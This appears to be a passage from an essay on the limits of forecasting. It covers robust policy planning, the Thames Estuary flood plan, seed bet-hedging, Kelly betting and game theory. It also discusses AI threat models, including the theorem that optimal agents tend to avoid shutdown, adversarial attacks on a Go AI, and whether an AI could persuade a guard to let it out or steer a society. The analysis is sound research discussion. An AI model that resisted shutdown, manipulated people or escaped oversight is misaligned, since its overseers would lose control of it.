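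So they tried a plan that set a ten-year target and adjusted policy every year to meet it. Using a computer search, they found that this plan failed if reducing pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, because the rigid target wrecked those countries' economies. Their next plan, Safety Valve, had a similar target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost passed 1% of a region's output.

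Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. In the worst one, pollution grew unchecked and led to waves of epidemics. Lempert and his colleagues calculated that someone should abandon Safety Valve for the best alternative only if each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. By their formula, this would give the 51 a combined probability of about 18%, compared with 2% if all the futures were equally likely. Nobody knows the true figure, but it is easier to argue about one probability than about dozens. (They meant the study to illustrate the method, not to recommend a policy.)

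### Warning signs and what they trigger

Safety Valve did better than the fixed plans because it responded to events. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way to design plans that respond this way. Planners take only the actions they need soon, and map out which actions could follow. They estimate each action's tipping point, the conditions in which it would no longer meet their objectives. They also choose signposts, which are measurements to monitor, and triggers, which are the values of those measurements at which they will change course.

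In one example, the current policy stops working after four years, and planners can then switch to any of four actions. Actions A and D would last for the rest of the century. Action B would last only about five years, so they would soon have to switch again. Action C would last unless one particular scenario came true. Haasnoot and colleagues draw these choices like a metro map, with stations where planners can switch actions.

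A receding-horizon planner also takes one step and then looks again. The map adds a record of which later steps each choice leaves open. The dates on it can be rough. It may be enough to know that an action will last between 40 and 60 years, and probably about 50.

### The Thames plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan of this kind for the Thames Estuary in 2012. Defences there protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of property. The most important is the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that close across the river to keep out storm surges.

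The planners had to allow for a wide range of sea levels. PreventionWeb reports that research on the estuary reduced the worst case for the rise in maximum water levels this century from 4.2 to 2.7 metres, so London would probably not need a barrage that shut out every tide. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) adopts a high scenario in which the average sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rises by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.7 metres, because maximum water levels include storm surges. The sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018.

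The agency fixes in advance how high it will raise the walls and changes only the dates. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows how to set a decision point. Planners estimate when the sea will reach the level at which they need a new defence, then subtract the time it takes to plan and build it. Suppose London needs a new defence after another 30 cm of sea-level rise, and planning and building it takes 30 years. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea will take 83 years to rise that far, so the decision can wait 53 years. If the sea rises twice as fast, the decision can wait only about 12 years. As with the slow magnet on the pinball table, the forecast has to cover the delay before an action takes effect, which here is 30 years.

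The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and the number of times the barrier closes. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the results of the first full review:

| Action | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
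| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The height of the upstream walls determines how often the barrier has to close. Higher walls would let ordinary high tides through safely. If the barrier closes more than about 50 times a year, engineers won't have enough time to maintain it. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier's future. The 2012 plan favoured two, but the update keeps them all open because their costs and benefits now look much closer.

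The Thames also shows how noisy a warning sign can be. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but in most years it has closed no more than five times. By 2020 the agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures, even though the sea was rising faster. Anyone who waited for a clear trend before acting might wait too long. A better model of storm surges might reveal the trend sooner, but some of the evidence can come only from future years.

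In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the agency's "wait-and-see attitude". She points out that the existing barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953. The new timetable leaves 30 years between the decision and the deadline.

It is too early to say whether the plan has worked. Haasnoot and colleagues cite an earlier group of planners who argued that a single plan cannot prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs alongside it for comparison.

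### What it is worth to wait

Keeping options open can replace a forecast when an agent expects to learn something useful before it has to commit. Suppose a company can build a port for £100 million. In a year, the government will decide whether to build a railway to the site. The port would be worth £180 million with the railway and £60 million without it, and both decisions are equally likely.

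If the company builds now, its expected gain is £20 million. If it waits for the government's decision, it can build only if the railway is coming, so its expected gain is half of £80 million, or £40 million. Even if the delay reduces this by a tenth, waiting is worth £36 million. A company that could predict the decision perfectly would expect £40 million, so waiting gives most of the benefit of a perfect forecast without requiring one.

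Competition can remove this advantage. If a rival has more than about a 44% chance of taking the site during the year, the company should build now and accept the risk.

### Do most goals favour having options?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a theorem about which goals favour keeping options open. In the theorem, a goal is a reward function, which gives every state of the world a numerical score.

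Imagine an agent that can go through one of two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a hall with three rooms. The agent has to stay forever in the room it chooses, and its goal determines how it ranks the four rooms. The best room is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible rankings, so the door with more options is the better choice for three quarters of them.

The theorem extends this to more complicated environments that have the right kind of symmetry. Roughly, everything worth reaching after one action must have a matching copy among what the agent can reach after the other. The action with more options then suits most reward functions, in the sense that if we rearrange any reward function's scores among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour that action as favour the other. If shutting an agent down leaves it in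 one permanent state, and staying on lets it reach many such states, most reward functions favour staying on.

The theorem doesn't establish that trained AI systems will resist shutdown. It applies to optimal policies, which earn as much reward as possible. Trained systems fall short of this, and a system that learned by being rewarded need not have reward as its goal. Developers also don't choose reward functions at random, and they can deliberately pick one of the less common ones by rewarding a system for shutting down when asked. The symmetry can also fail if keeping options open reduces the agent's reward, for instance if there is a penalty for entering the hall.

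The agent in the theorem also differs from the company with the port because it already knows everything about its environment. The one who is uncertain is an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal. If the observer knows that the agent is very good at achieving its goal, the theorem gives some reason to expect the agent to keep its options open. That reason is weaker if the observer also knows something about how the agent acquired its goal.

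### What can go wrong

A planner can test a plan only against futures that somebody's model can produce. Lempert and his colleagues asked RAND experts to invent surprises that might make Safety Valve fail. The experts suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to people today. The plan survived all of these, but when a technological leap was allowed for, its failures had to be only about half as likely as before for another plan to be better. Lempert and his colleagues admit that a more thorough exercise would undoubtedly have found surprises that cast doubt on the plan.

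More computation lets planners test more combinations of uncertain factors. Twenty factors with five possible values each give about 95 trillion combinations, and a computer a thousand times faster could cover only about four more factors in the same time. But a good search for failures doesn't have to try every combination, so a superintelligence could probably do far better than this. Faster computers don't help with factors that nobody has put in the model. Finding those takes a better understanding of the world, and even a superintelligence couldn't be sure it had found them all.

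Robust plans also give up some performance. The town with the wide foundations pays £5 million more than it needed to in every future. That is a small price for protection against the sea, but a similar sacrifice could be a serious handicap in a race. If several rivals each bet everything on a different future, one of them may well guess right and beat the robust planner. Lempert and his colleagues say that robustness suits people who worry about losses, and may not suit a leader who would see it as a failure to miss "a fleeting chance to overturn the established order." An agent trying to take over the world might be in that leader's position. A superintelligence could search for a robust plan that gives up less performance, but there may not be one. In Safety Valve's worst future, even the best available plan did very badly.

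Options cost money whether or not anyone uses them. The town has to pay for the wide foundations even if the sea hardly rises, and the Environment Agency has to reassess all the options for the barrier by 2030. More computation could help show which options are worth their price. Flexibility can also be a disadvantage in itself. Lempert and his colleagues mention the game of chicken, analysed by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who obviously can't turn the wheel has an advantage over one who can.

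Some actions can't be done in stages. A half-built flood barrier doesn't keep water out, and a general can't test a surprise attack on a small scale first, because the first shots warn the enemy. More computation would let the general simulate the attack many more times, but the plan would still depend on a forecast of how the enemy will respond.

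## Hedging, and what it costs compared with knowing

Desert annuals live for a single season, so only their seeds last from one year to the next. If all the seeds germinated after the first winter rain and a drought followed, the plants would die before making new seeds and the line would end. Desert annuals avoid this because some of their seeds stay dormant in the soil, even when conditions look good. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average return to avoid ruin when conditions vary unpredictably. Unlike a town that builds one robust flood wall, these plants divide their seeds between two actions that suit opposite futures.

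### How many seeds should germinate?

The ecologist Dan Cohen modelled this choice in 1966. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* sets out a simple version with only two kinds of year. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves five new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed has a 90% chance of surviving until the next year, whatever the weather. If a share g of the seeds germinates, the number of seeds is multiplied each year by

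5g + 0.9(1 − g) in a good year, and 0.9(1 − g) in a bad year.

| Share germinating | Good year | Bad year | Average of the two | Long-run growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 39% | 2.50 | 0.55 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 3.36 | 0.36 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 4.18 | 0.18 | 2.18 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |

Having every seed germinate gives the best average result, but a plant line that did this would die out in the first bad year. Its chance of lasting ten years would be about one in a thousand.

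The average is misleading because each year's growth multiplies the result of the year before. If 80% of the seeds germinate, a good year and a bad year together multiply the line by 4.18 × 0.18, or about 0.75, so it loses a quarter of its seeds every two years. That is equivalent to multiplying by √0.75, or about 0.87, every year, which is the geometric mean. Over a long period about half the years are good, so nearly every line's growth rate is close to this mean. The ordinary average is higher only because a few lines have a long run of good years and become enormous.

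To find the best share, take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, and maximise

½ ln(0.9 + 4.1g) + ½ ln(0.9(1 − g))

Long-run growth is highest when 4.1(1 − g) = 0.9 + 4.1g, which gives g = 3.2/8.2, or about 0.39. The population then grows by a factor of about 1.17 a year.

If the seeds could predict whether the coming year would be good or bad, they would all germinate in good years and stay dormant in bad ones. Their numbers would multiply by an average of √(5 × 0.9), or about 2.12, a year. Over 20 years, half of them good, the hedging line would grow about 24-fold and the forecasting line about 3.4 million-fold, if there were room for so many plants.

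### Seeds in the Sonoran Desert

If desert plants hedge this way, species whose reproductive success varies more from year to year should keep more of their seeds dormant. Venable (2007) tested this in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* with 22 years of data on ten species, and found that those with more variable success did have lower germination rates.

Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within-and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, compared real plants with the best possible hedge, using up to 32 years of data on 12 species at a site in Tucson, Arizona. Researchers visited after every autumn and winter rain, mapped the new seedlings and followed each one until it died. They also took soil cores to count the seeds that hadn't germinated. The average share germinating ranged from 9% in one species to 69% in another. A model that included competition between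 plants predicted these shares fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65, though the share that actually germinated was often lower than the model's optimum.

They also estimated the benefit of perfect knowledge by simulating a rare mutant whose seeds all germinated in years when germinating was advantageous and all stayed dormant in other years. Competing against plants that germinated the same share of seeds every year, the mutant multiplied by between 1.50 and 2.35 a year, depending on the species. A factor of 1 would mean it did no better than its competitors. The real plants had a little of this foresight. In all 12 species, more seeds tended to germinate in years that turned out well, but three species did worse with their actual variation in germination than they would have with a fixed share.

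Hedging doesn't explain every dormant seed. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns*, studied 20 populations of a Californian wildflower, using 15 years of monitoring and three years of experiments on buried seeds. Delayed germination raised long-term growth in only seven populations. By their calculations, the best share of seeds to germinate was two to five times the share that did, and populations that faced more risk did not keep more seeds dormant. Their model leaves out competition between plants, which Gremer and her colleagues say can favour delay even if the weather never varies.

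A laboratory experiment shows the benefit of hedging more directly. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* describes heating *Arabidopsis* seeds and seedlings to 49°C for half an hour, which kills seedlings but doesn't harm ungerminated seeds. When the heat came five or eight days after sowing, genetic lines with more variable germination times had more living seedlings at the end.

### Dormant bacteria

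An antibiotic that kills nearly all the bacteria in a culture often leaves a few alive, known as persisters. In *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch*, Balaban, Merrin, Chait and colleagues (2004) followed single cells of *E. coli* in microfluidic devices, which hold bacteria in tiny channels under a microscope. According to *Phenotypic heterogeneity in persisters*, they filmed the cells before, during and after treatment. They mostly used a mutant with about a thousand times the usual number of persisters, because persisters are too rare in normal strains to study easily. The survivors had been growing slowly or not at all before the drug arrived, so their slow growth was not a reaction to it. Cells were switching between this state and the normal one.

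In ordinary *E. coli*, only about one cell in 100,000 to one in a million is a persister. The population therefore gives up almost no growth by keeping persisters, and a billion cells would still leave 1,000 to 10,000 survivors. If one cell in 100,000 survives, the population can recover in about 17 doublings.

More recent work suggests that survival is not always linked to slow growth. *Survival of ampicillin-treated uropathogenic Escherichia coli is independent of single-cell growth rates* used a strain from a patient with a kidney infection instead of a high-persistence mutant, and found that survival did not depend on how fast a cell had been growing. In *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival*, Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) report that persisters survive in more than one way. Slow growth before treatment may explain survival better in the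 mutant than in ordinary bacteria.

### Guessing or sensing

A cell could detect a change in its surroundings and respond, instead of switching at random. Kussell and Leibler compared these strategies in 2005, using a model with many environments and many cell states in which sensing carried a penalty. According to *Switching and growth for microbial populations in catastrophic responsive environments* (2009), they concluded that random switching can be a good way to avoid the disadvantages of sensing. A sensor may be inaccurate, and it may burden the cell even when nothing changes.

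Random switching still depends on knowing how often the environment changes. *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (2017) found that when changes are slow, a population grows fastest if its cells switch about as often as the environment does. Most cells then suit the present conditions, and a minority are ready for the next change. Evolution can tune the rate of switching over many generations without any cell forecasting a change.

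Sensing the present is useful only if it helps predict the future. *Phenotypic diversity and population growth in fluctuating environment* (2009) models organisms that can sense the previous environment before choosing how to develop. If the environment changes rarely, they do best by developing as if it will stay the same. If each environment is independent of the last, sensing doesn't help them. The Sonoran plants may be in the second situation, because earlier studies found no evidence that one year's seed yield was correlated with the next year's.

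### What a bit of forecast is worth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them. The teams are equally matched, so bets pay even money. If the wire is never wrong, he can bet everything on each game and double his money. Each result gives him one bit of information, and each doubling counts as one bit of growth.

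Now suppose the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p. Betting everything still gives the highest expected winnings, but the gambler will eventually go broke. Kelly showed that his money grows fastest in the long run if he bets a fraction q − p of it each time. The growth per bet, measured in doublings, is then

1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

which is exactly the amount of information that the wire carries. If the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler should bet 20% of his money on each game, and it will grow by about 2% per game. If he bets 40%, he will slowly lose money, even though every bet is in his favour.

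In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018) proved a similar result for living things. A cue, such as a change in temperature, can't raise a population's growth rate by more than the information it carries about the environment, whatever the payoffs. For example, if good and bad years are equally likely, a population without a forecast could have half its members act as if the year would be good and half as if it would be bad. Half of them would always be doing what a population with a perfect forecast does, so the informed population can grow at most twice as fast.

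In Cohen's model, a perfect forecast of whether the year will be good carries one bit of information. It raises growth from 1.17 to 2.12, a factor of 1.81, or about 0.86 bits a year (log₂ 1.81). This is 0.14 bits short of the one-bit limit because the plant has fewer options than a gambler. A gambler certain of a bad year would bet on it, but a plant can only leave all its seeds dormant.

The same calculation gives the value of imperfect forecasts:

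| Forecast is right | Information (bits) | Gain in growth (bits) | Long-run growth per year | Share germinating after a "good" forecast | Share germinating after a "bad" forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 39% | 39% |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 51% | 27% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.42 | 76% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.67 | 88% | 0% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.86 | 2.12 | 100% | 0% |

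A weak forecast helps surprisingly little in a single year. Even a plant with a 90% accurate forecast should keep about an eighth of its seeds dormant when a good year is forecast, because the forecast will sometimes be wrong.

Repetition can make a small gain large, as it does with the casino's edge. With a 2% gain per game, Kelly's gambler would typically have about seven times his original money after 100 games, if he could reinvest his winnings and the odds stayed the same. But Kelly points out that heavy betting on a profitable outcome tends to shorten the odds on it.

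### When hedging is not enough

Hedging becomes more wasteful as the number of possible futures grows. Bergstrom and Lachmann give an example with ten equally likely environments, each of which kills every organism not suited to it. Without information, the best a population can do is divide itself equally among ten types, one suited to each environment, and nine tenths of it dies every generation. One bit of information narrows the possibilities to five and doubles the number of survivors. An agent preparing for hundreds of different futures would have few resources for each, unless one preparation served many of them.

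Like the casino's averages, hedging works badly when the bets share a cause of failure. Dormant seeds are a good hedge against drought because drought doesn't kill them. But suppose each year has a 1-in-50 chance of a flood that washes away the soil and every seed in it. The line's chance of lasting a century would be only about 13%, however it divided its seeds.

If risks are separate, however, there may be no need to hold anything back. If each seed's luck were independent, instead of all seeds sharing the same weather, a large population could let every seed germinate and grow about 2.5-fold each year. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) reports simulations in which risk-taking evolved when there was less correlation between individuals. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife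 allows him a dollar a week to bet, but won't let him reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, because losing it doesn't reduce what he can bet next week.

A line that survives by hedging may still lose out to competitors. If a hedging line and a forecasting line in Cohen's model start with equal numbers, the forecasters will outnumber the hedgers by about 380 to 1 after five good years and five bad ones. In a desert with limited room, the forecasters could crowd out the hedgers even if the hedgers never had a disastrous year.

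Hedging can also rule out success when there is only one attempt. Suppose a line of plants has one chance to take over a clearing, and must multiply its seeds fivefold in a single season to succeed. If every seed germinates, it has a 50% chance. If only 39% germinate, it can't grow more than 2.5-fold, so it is certain to fail. Kelly's argument for cautious betting doesn't apply here, because it assumes the game continues. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, he writes, the right choice depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. A bid for power might be a single attempt like this. If the clearing stayed open for several years, a forecast would help the plants much more than a hedge, because they could keep their seeds dormant until a good year was coming and then let them all germinate.

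## Opponents who make themselves unpredictable

Human opponents are harder to deal with than the rain a desert plant faces. The rain doesn't depend on how many seeds the plant keeps dormant, but human opponents try to find out what an agent will do and to hide what they will do themselves. Game theory, the mathematics of such contests, gives an exact limit on how well anyone can do against an opponent who chooses at random.

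### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time, showing heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins £1 from the second. If they differ, the second player wins £1 from the first.

Suppose a superintelligence is the first player, and a person is the second and tosses the coin instead of choosing a side. If the superintelligence plays heads with probability p, its average gain per round is

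p(½ − ½) + (1 − p)(½ − ½) = 0

whatever p is. Knowing everything about the person's past and the state of their brain wouldn't help, as long as the superintelligence can't foresee or influence the toss. Over 10,000 rounds, luck will typically put one side about £100 ahead, but it could equally well be either side.

Now suppose the superintelligence wins £3 when the coins match and still loses only £1 when they differ. Against the same coin-tossing person, its average gain is

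½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1

The person is as unpredictable as before but now loses an average of £1 a round. They can't do better by playing differently, because the superintelligence can toss its own coin and gain that average whatever they do. It still guesses right only half the time, so its advantage comes entirely from the new stakes.

A general who has to cross a mountain range by one of two passes can toss a coin to choose between them. An enemy with only enough troops to block one pass will guess wrong half the time, but an enemy with enough troops to block both doesn't need to guess.

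### What the minimax theorem assumes

Choosing at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy. In 1928 von Neumann proved a general result about such strategies, the minimax theorem. Let E(x, y) be the first player's average gain when the two players use the mixed strategies x and y. Then

max over x of [min over y of E(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of E(x, y)] = v

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows x and replies as well as possible. The right side is the lowest average payoff to which the second player can hold the first. By the theorem, both equal v, the value of the game, which is 0 in ordinary matching pennies and 1 with the new stakes. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) explain in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that each player can work out a safe strategy in isolation, so neither has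 to predict the other. When both play safe strategies, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

The theorem covers two-player games with a fixed, finite list of moves, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It also assumes the players can randomise in secret and care only about their average result. These assumptions often fail outside games. People who would lose £1 a round may be able to refuse to play, and a third player can take sides.

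Players also need to know the stakes to work out the right odds. Suppose a match on heads pays the superintelligence £3, a match on tails pays it £1, and it loses £1 if the coins differ. The person should play heads only a third of the time, which holds the superintelligence to an average of 33p a round. If the person doesn't know the stakes have changed and keeps tossing a fair coin, the superintelligence can play heads every time and gain an average of £1 a round.

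### People are bad at being random

People who try to choose at random without a coin or a die usually fail. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes people as bad at behaving randomly, and notes that an opponent can exploit any pattern or bias. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) report a laboratory experiment in which they repeatedly paired players at random. The group's choices kept cycling, although the equilibrium is to play each move with probability one third.

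Even a weak habit is costly if the game goes on long enough. If someone playing matching pennies for £1 a round repeats their previous move 60% of the time, an opponent who copies that move gains an average of 20p a round, or about £2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Tossing a coin to choose each move would solve this problem, but people can't make every decision that way. The general can choose a pass at random, but his army has to eat whichever way it goes, so a spy can learn which pass he chose by watching where the food arrives.

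A poker player can win without knowing what cards the opponents hold. In 2019 the program Pluribus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em over thousands of hands. A simplified two-player example shows how this is possible.

Suppose there is £100 in the pot. Ann has the winning hand half the time, and only she knows when. She can bet £100 or decline to bet. If she declines, the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, Bob tosses a coin to decide whether to pay £100 to see her cards or give up the pot.

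When Ann bluffs with a losing hand, she wins £100 half the time and loses £100 half the time, so on average she gains nothing. When she bets with a winning hand, she collects £100 or £200, an average of £150. If she is too timid to bet with it, she collects only £100, which saves Bob an average of £50 even though he doesn't know what she is holding. A poker player with a good mixed strategy can often profit from an opponent's mistakes in this way, unlike a player who tosses a coin in matching pennies.

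(The minimax theorem doesn't cover games with six players, so it couldn't have guaranteed that Pluribus would win.)

### When learning becomes chaotic

Players may become unpredictable without trying to. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two simulated players who learn rock-paper-scissors from experience. Each player gradually makes more use of the moves that have been doing better than average:

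rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (average payoff of move i − player's overall average payoff)

where xᵢ is how often the player chooses move i. The rule contains no randomness. When a tie was worth nothing, the players' habits went round in regular cycles. When ties favoured one player at the other's expense, some starting points led to chaos, while others very close to them still led to regular cycles.

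In a regular cycle, a player who can extrapolate the other's habits will score better. Sato and his colleagues conjecture that if both players learn in sophisticated enough ways, they will either settle at the equilibrium or become chaotic, and in both cases neither can improve by forecasting the other. Every path, including a chaotic one, gives the same average payoff as the equilibrium, though with larger swings.

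The same thing happens in games other than rock-paper-scissors. Cheung and Piliouras proved that a standard family of learning rules is chaotic even in matching pennies, although the players' average behaviour over time still approaches the equilibrium. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated games with 50 possible moves and random payoffs. Learning tended to settle down when the players had short memories and one player's gain nearly equalled the other's loss. With long memories it was often chaotic, in so many dimensions that the players' behaviour was effectively random. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that the range of conditions in which learning settles down shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

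These results suggest that a superintelligence would find it hard to forecast a contest among many people who are all learning from one another, but it might be able to steer one. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (2024) describes a controller that learned how two simulated players behaved from only 11 samples, then adjusted the payoffs as they played. It made a chaotic game of rock-paper-scissors settle at the equilibrium. Real people learn in more complicated ways, and few agents can set the payoffs for everyone else.

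### Beating a stronger player

A less intelligent player can beat a more intelligent one, even at Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, without playing Go well. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Human experts can learn to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

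In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to add positions from the attack to the program's training. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. The third was a new Go program with a different kind of neural network.

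All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. The program with the different network also lost to ring attacks. The table gives results for the other two defences. KataGo's search is measured in "visits", which indicate how much it looks ahead before each move, and it is superhuman from about 64 visits.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
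| Extra positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last of the nine attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

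Looking further ahead helped KataGo but didn't make it safe. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the ring attack in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo searched sixteen times as much. The defences also took much more computing power than the attacks. Training the attacker in the last row took less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat.

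A superintelligence might have blind spots like this too, so its opponents could sometimes beat it without being more intelligent. But the attackers played huge numbers of practice games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could run its network on any position they liked. People fighting a superintelligence would probably lack this advantage, because it would have good reason not to let them practise on a copy of it.

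### Can anyone rehearse on a copy of a person?

AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain prevents a superintelligence from manipulating someone by simulating their brain, trying thousands of messages on the simulation, and sending the one that works best. Chaos among neurons can magnify small errors in less than a second, so even the best physically possible copy would soon stop behaving like the original. A superintelligence would have to rely on rules of thumb about how people tend to behave, as human manipulators do. Heninger, who wrote the page, thinks it plausible that the limit to this skill is fairly low.

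He admits that he hasn't made the obvious check of how well people can brainwash one another. He also accepts that much of human behaviour is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain aren't always chaotic and because some chaos has reliable statistics. One LessWrong reader replied that people are easy to manipulate anyway, and that many humans are already very good at manipulating others.

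*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

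The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals and did about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
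| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

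The AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false.

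### Influence without a forecast

The AI did all this without simulating anyone's brain. In the first three experiments, its general strategy with everyone was to supply a lot of relevant information. It could also read each reply before writing the next message, so it didn't have to plan the whole conversation in advance. Between two messages, any chaos among the participant's neurons had time to magnify small errors many times over, so the AI must have relied on something about people that this chaos doesn't change.

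The average effect of persuasion is also much easier to predict than one person's response. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. For any one opponent, the result was about as uncertain as a coin toss. But if the same rate held for 10,000 similar people, and their decisions were independent, about 4,800 would change sides, with a standard deviation of only 50. That would be enough for someone trying to win a close election, but less useful to an AI that had to persuade one particular guard to let it out, especially if a guard who refused would report the attempt.

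Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very mild test of that. The participants were also paid to discuss the proposals, and they spent a median of 14 minutes doing so. Few people would discuss a stranger's political messages for that long.

The effects faded, too. When Hackenburg and his colleagues contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

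This fits Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that it would be hard to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But it doesn't show that chaos is the reason, because people also forget arguments and hear new ones. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

### Opponents who push back

Nobody helped the participants in these experiments to resist. In a real struggle, other people would argue for the other side, expose false claims and warn their friends. They could cancel out a more intelligent agent's interventions, as one reader of Heninger and Johnson's post argues.

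On the pinball table, for example, a defender with a magnet could undo an attacker's push after the next bounce without knowing the attacker's plan. The same reader adds that an attacker who can't disable the defenders might instead introduce something self-repairing that keeps steering the system towards the attacker's goal. Among people, this might be a political movement whose members carry on after the attacker stops helping them.

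The defence works only if the defenders act quickly enough. A court that takes a year to decide can't cancel a push that does its damage in a week. A superintelligence might be much faster than any human institution. In the persuasion experiments, the AI replied almost instantly, and it lost its lead when the researchers slowed it down.

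## Making society predictable by controlling it

An agent that finds people hard to forecast could try to simplify life across a whole country until it can predict what people will do. Painting lines on a warehouse floor works in a similar way, because a robot that follows them doesn't need to be good at finding its way. Governments have been simplifying their countries for centuries, so there is some evidence on how well this works.

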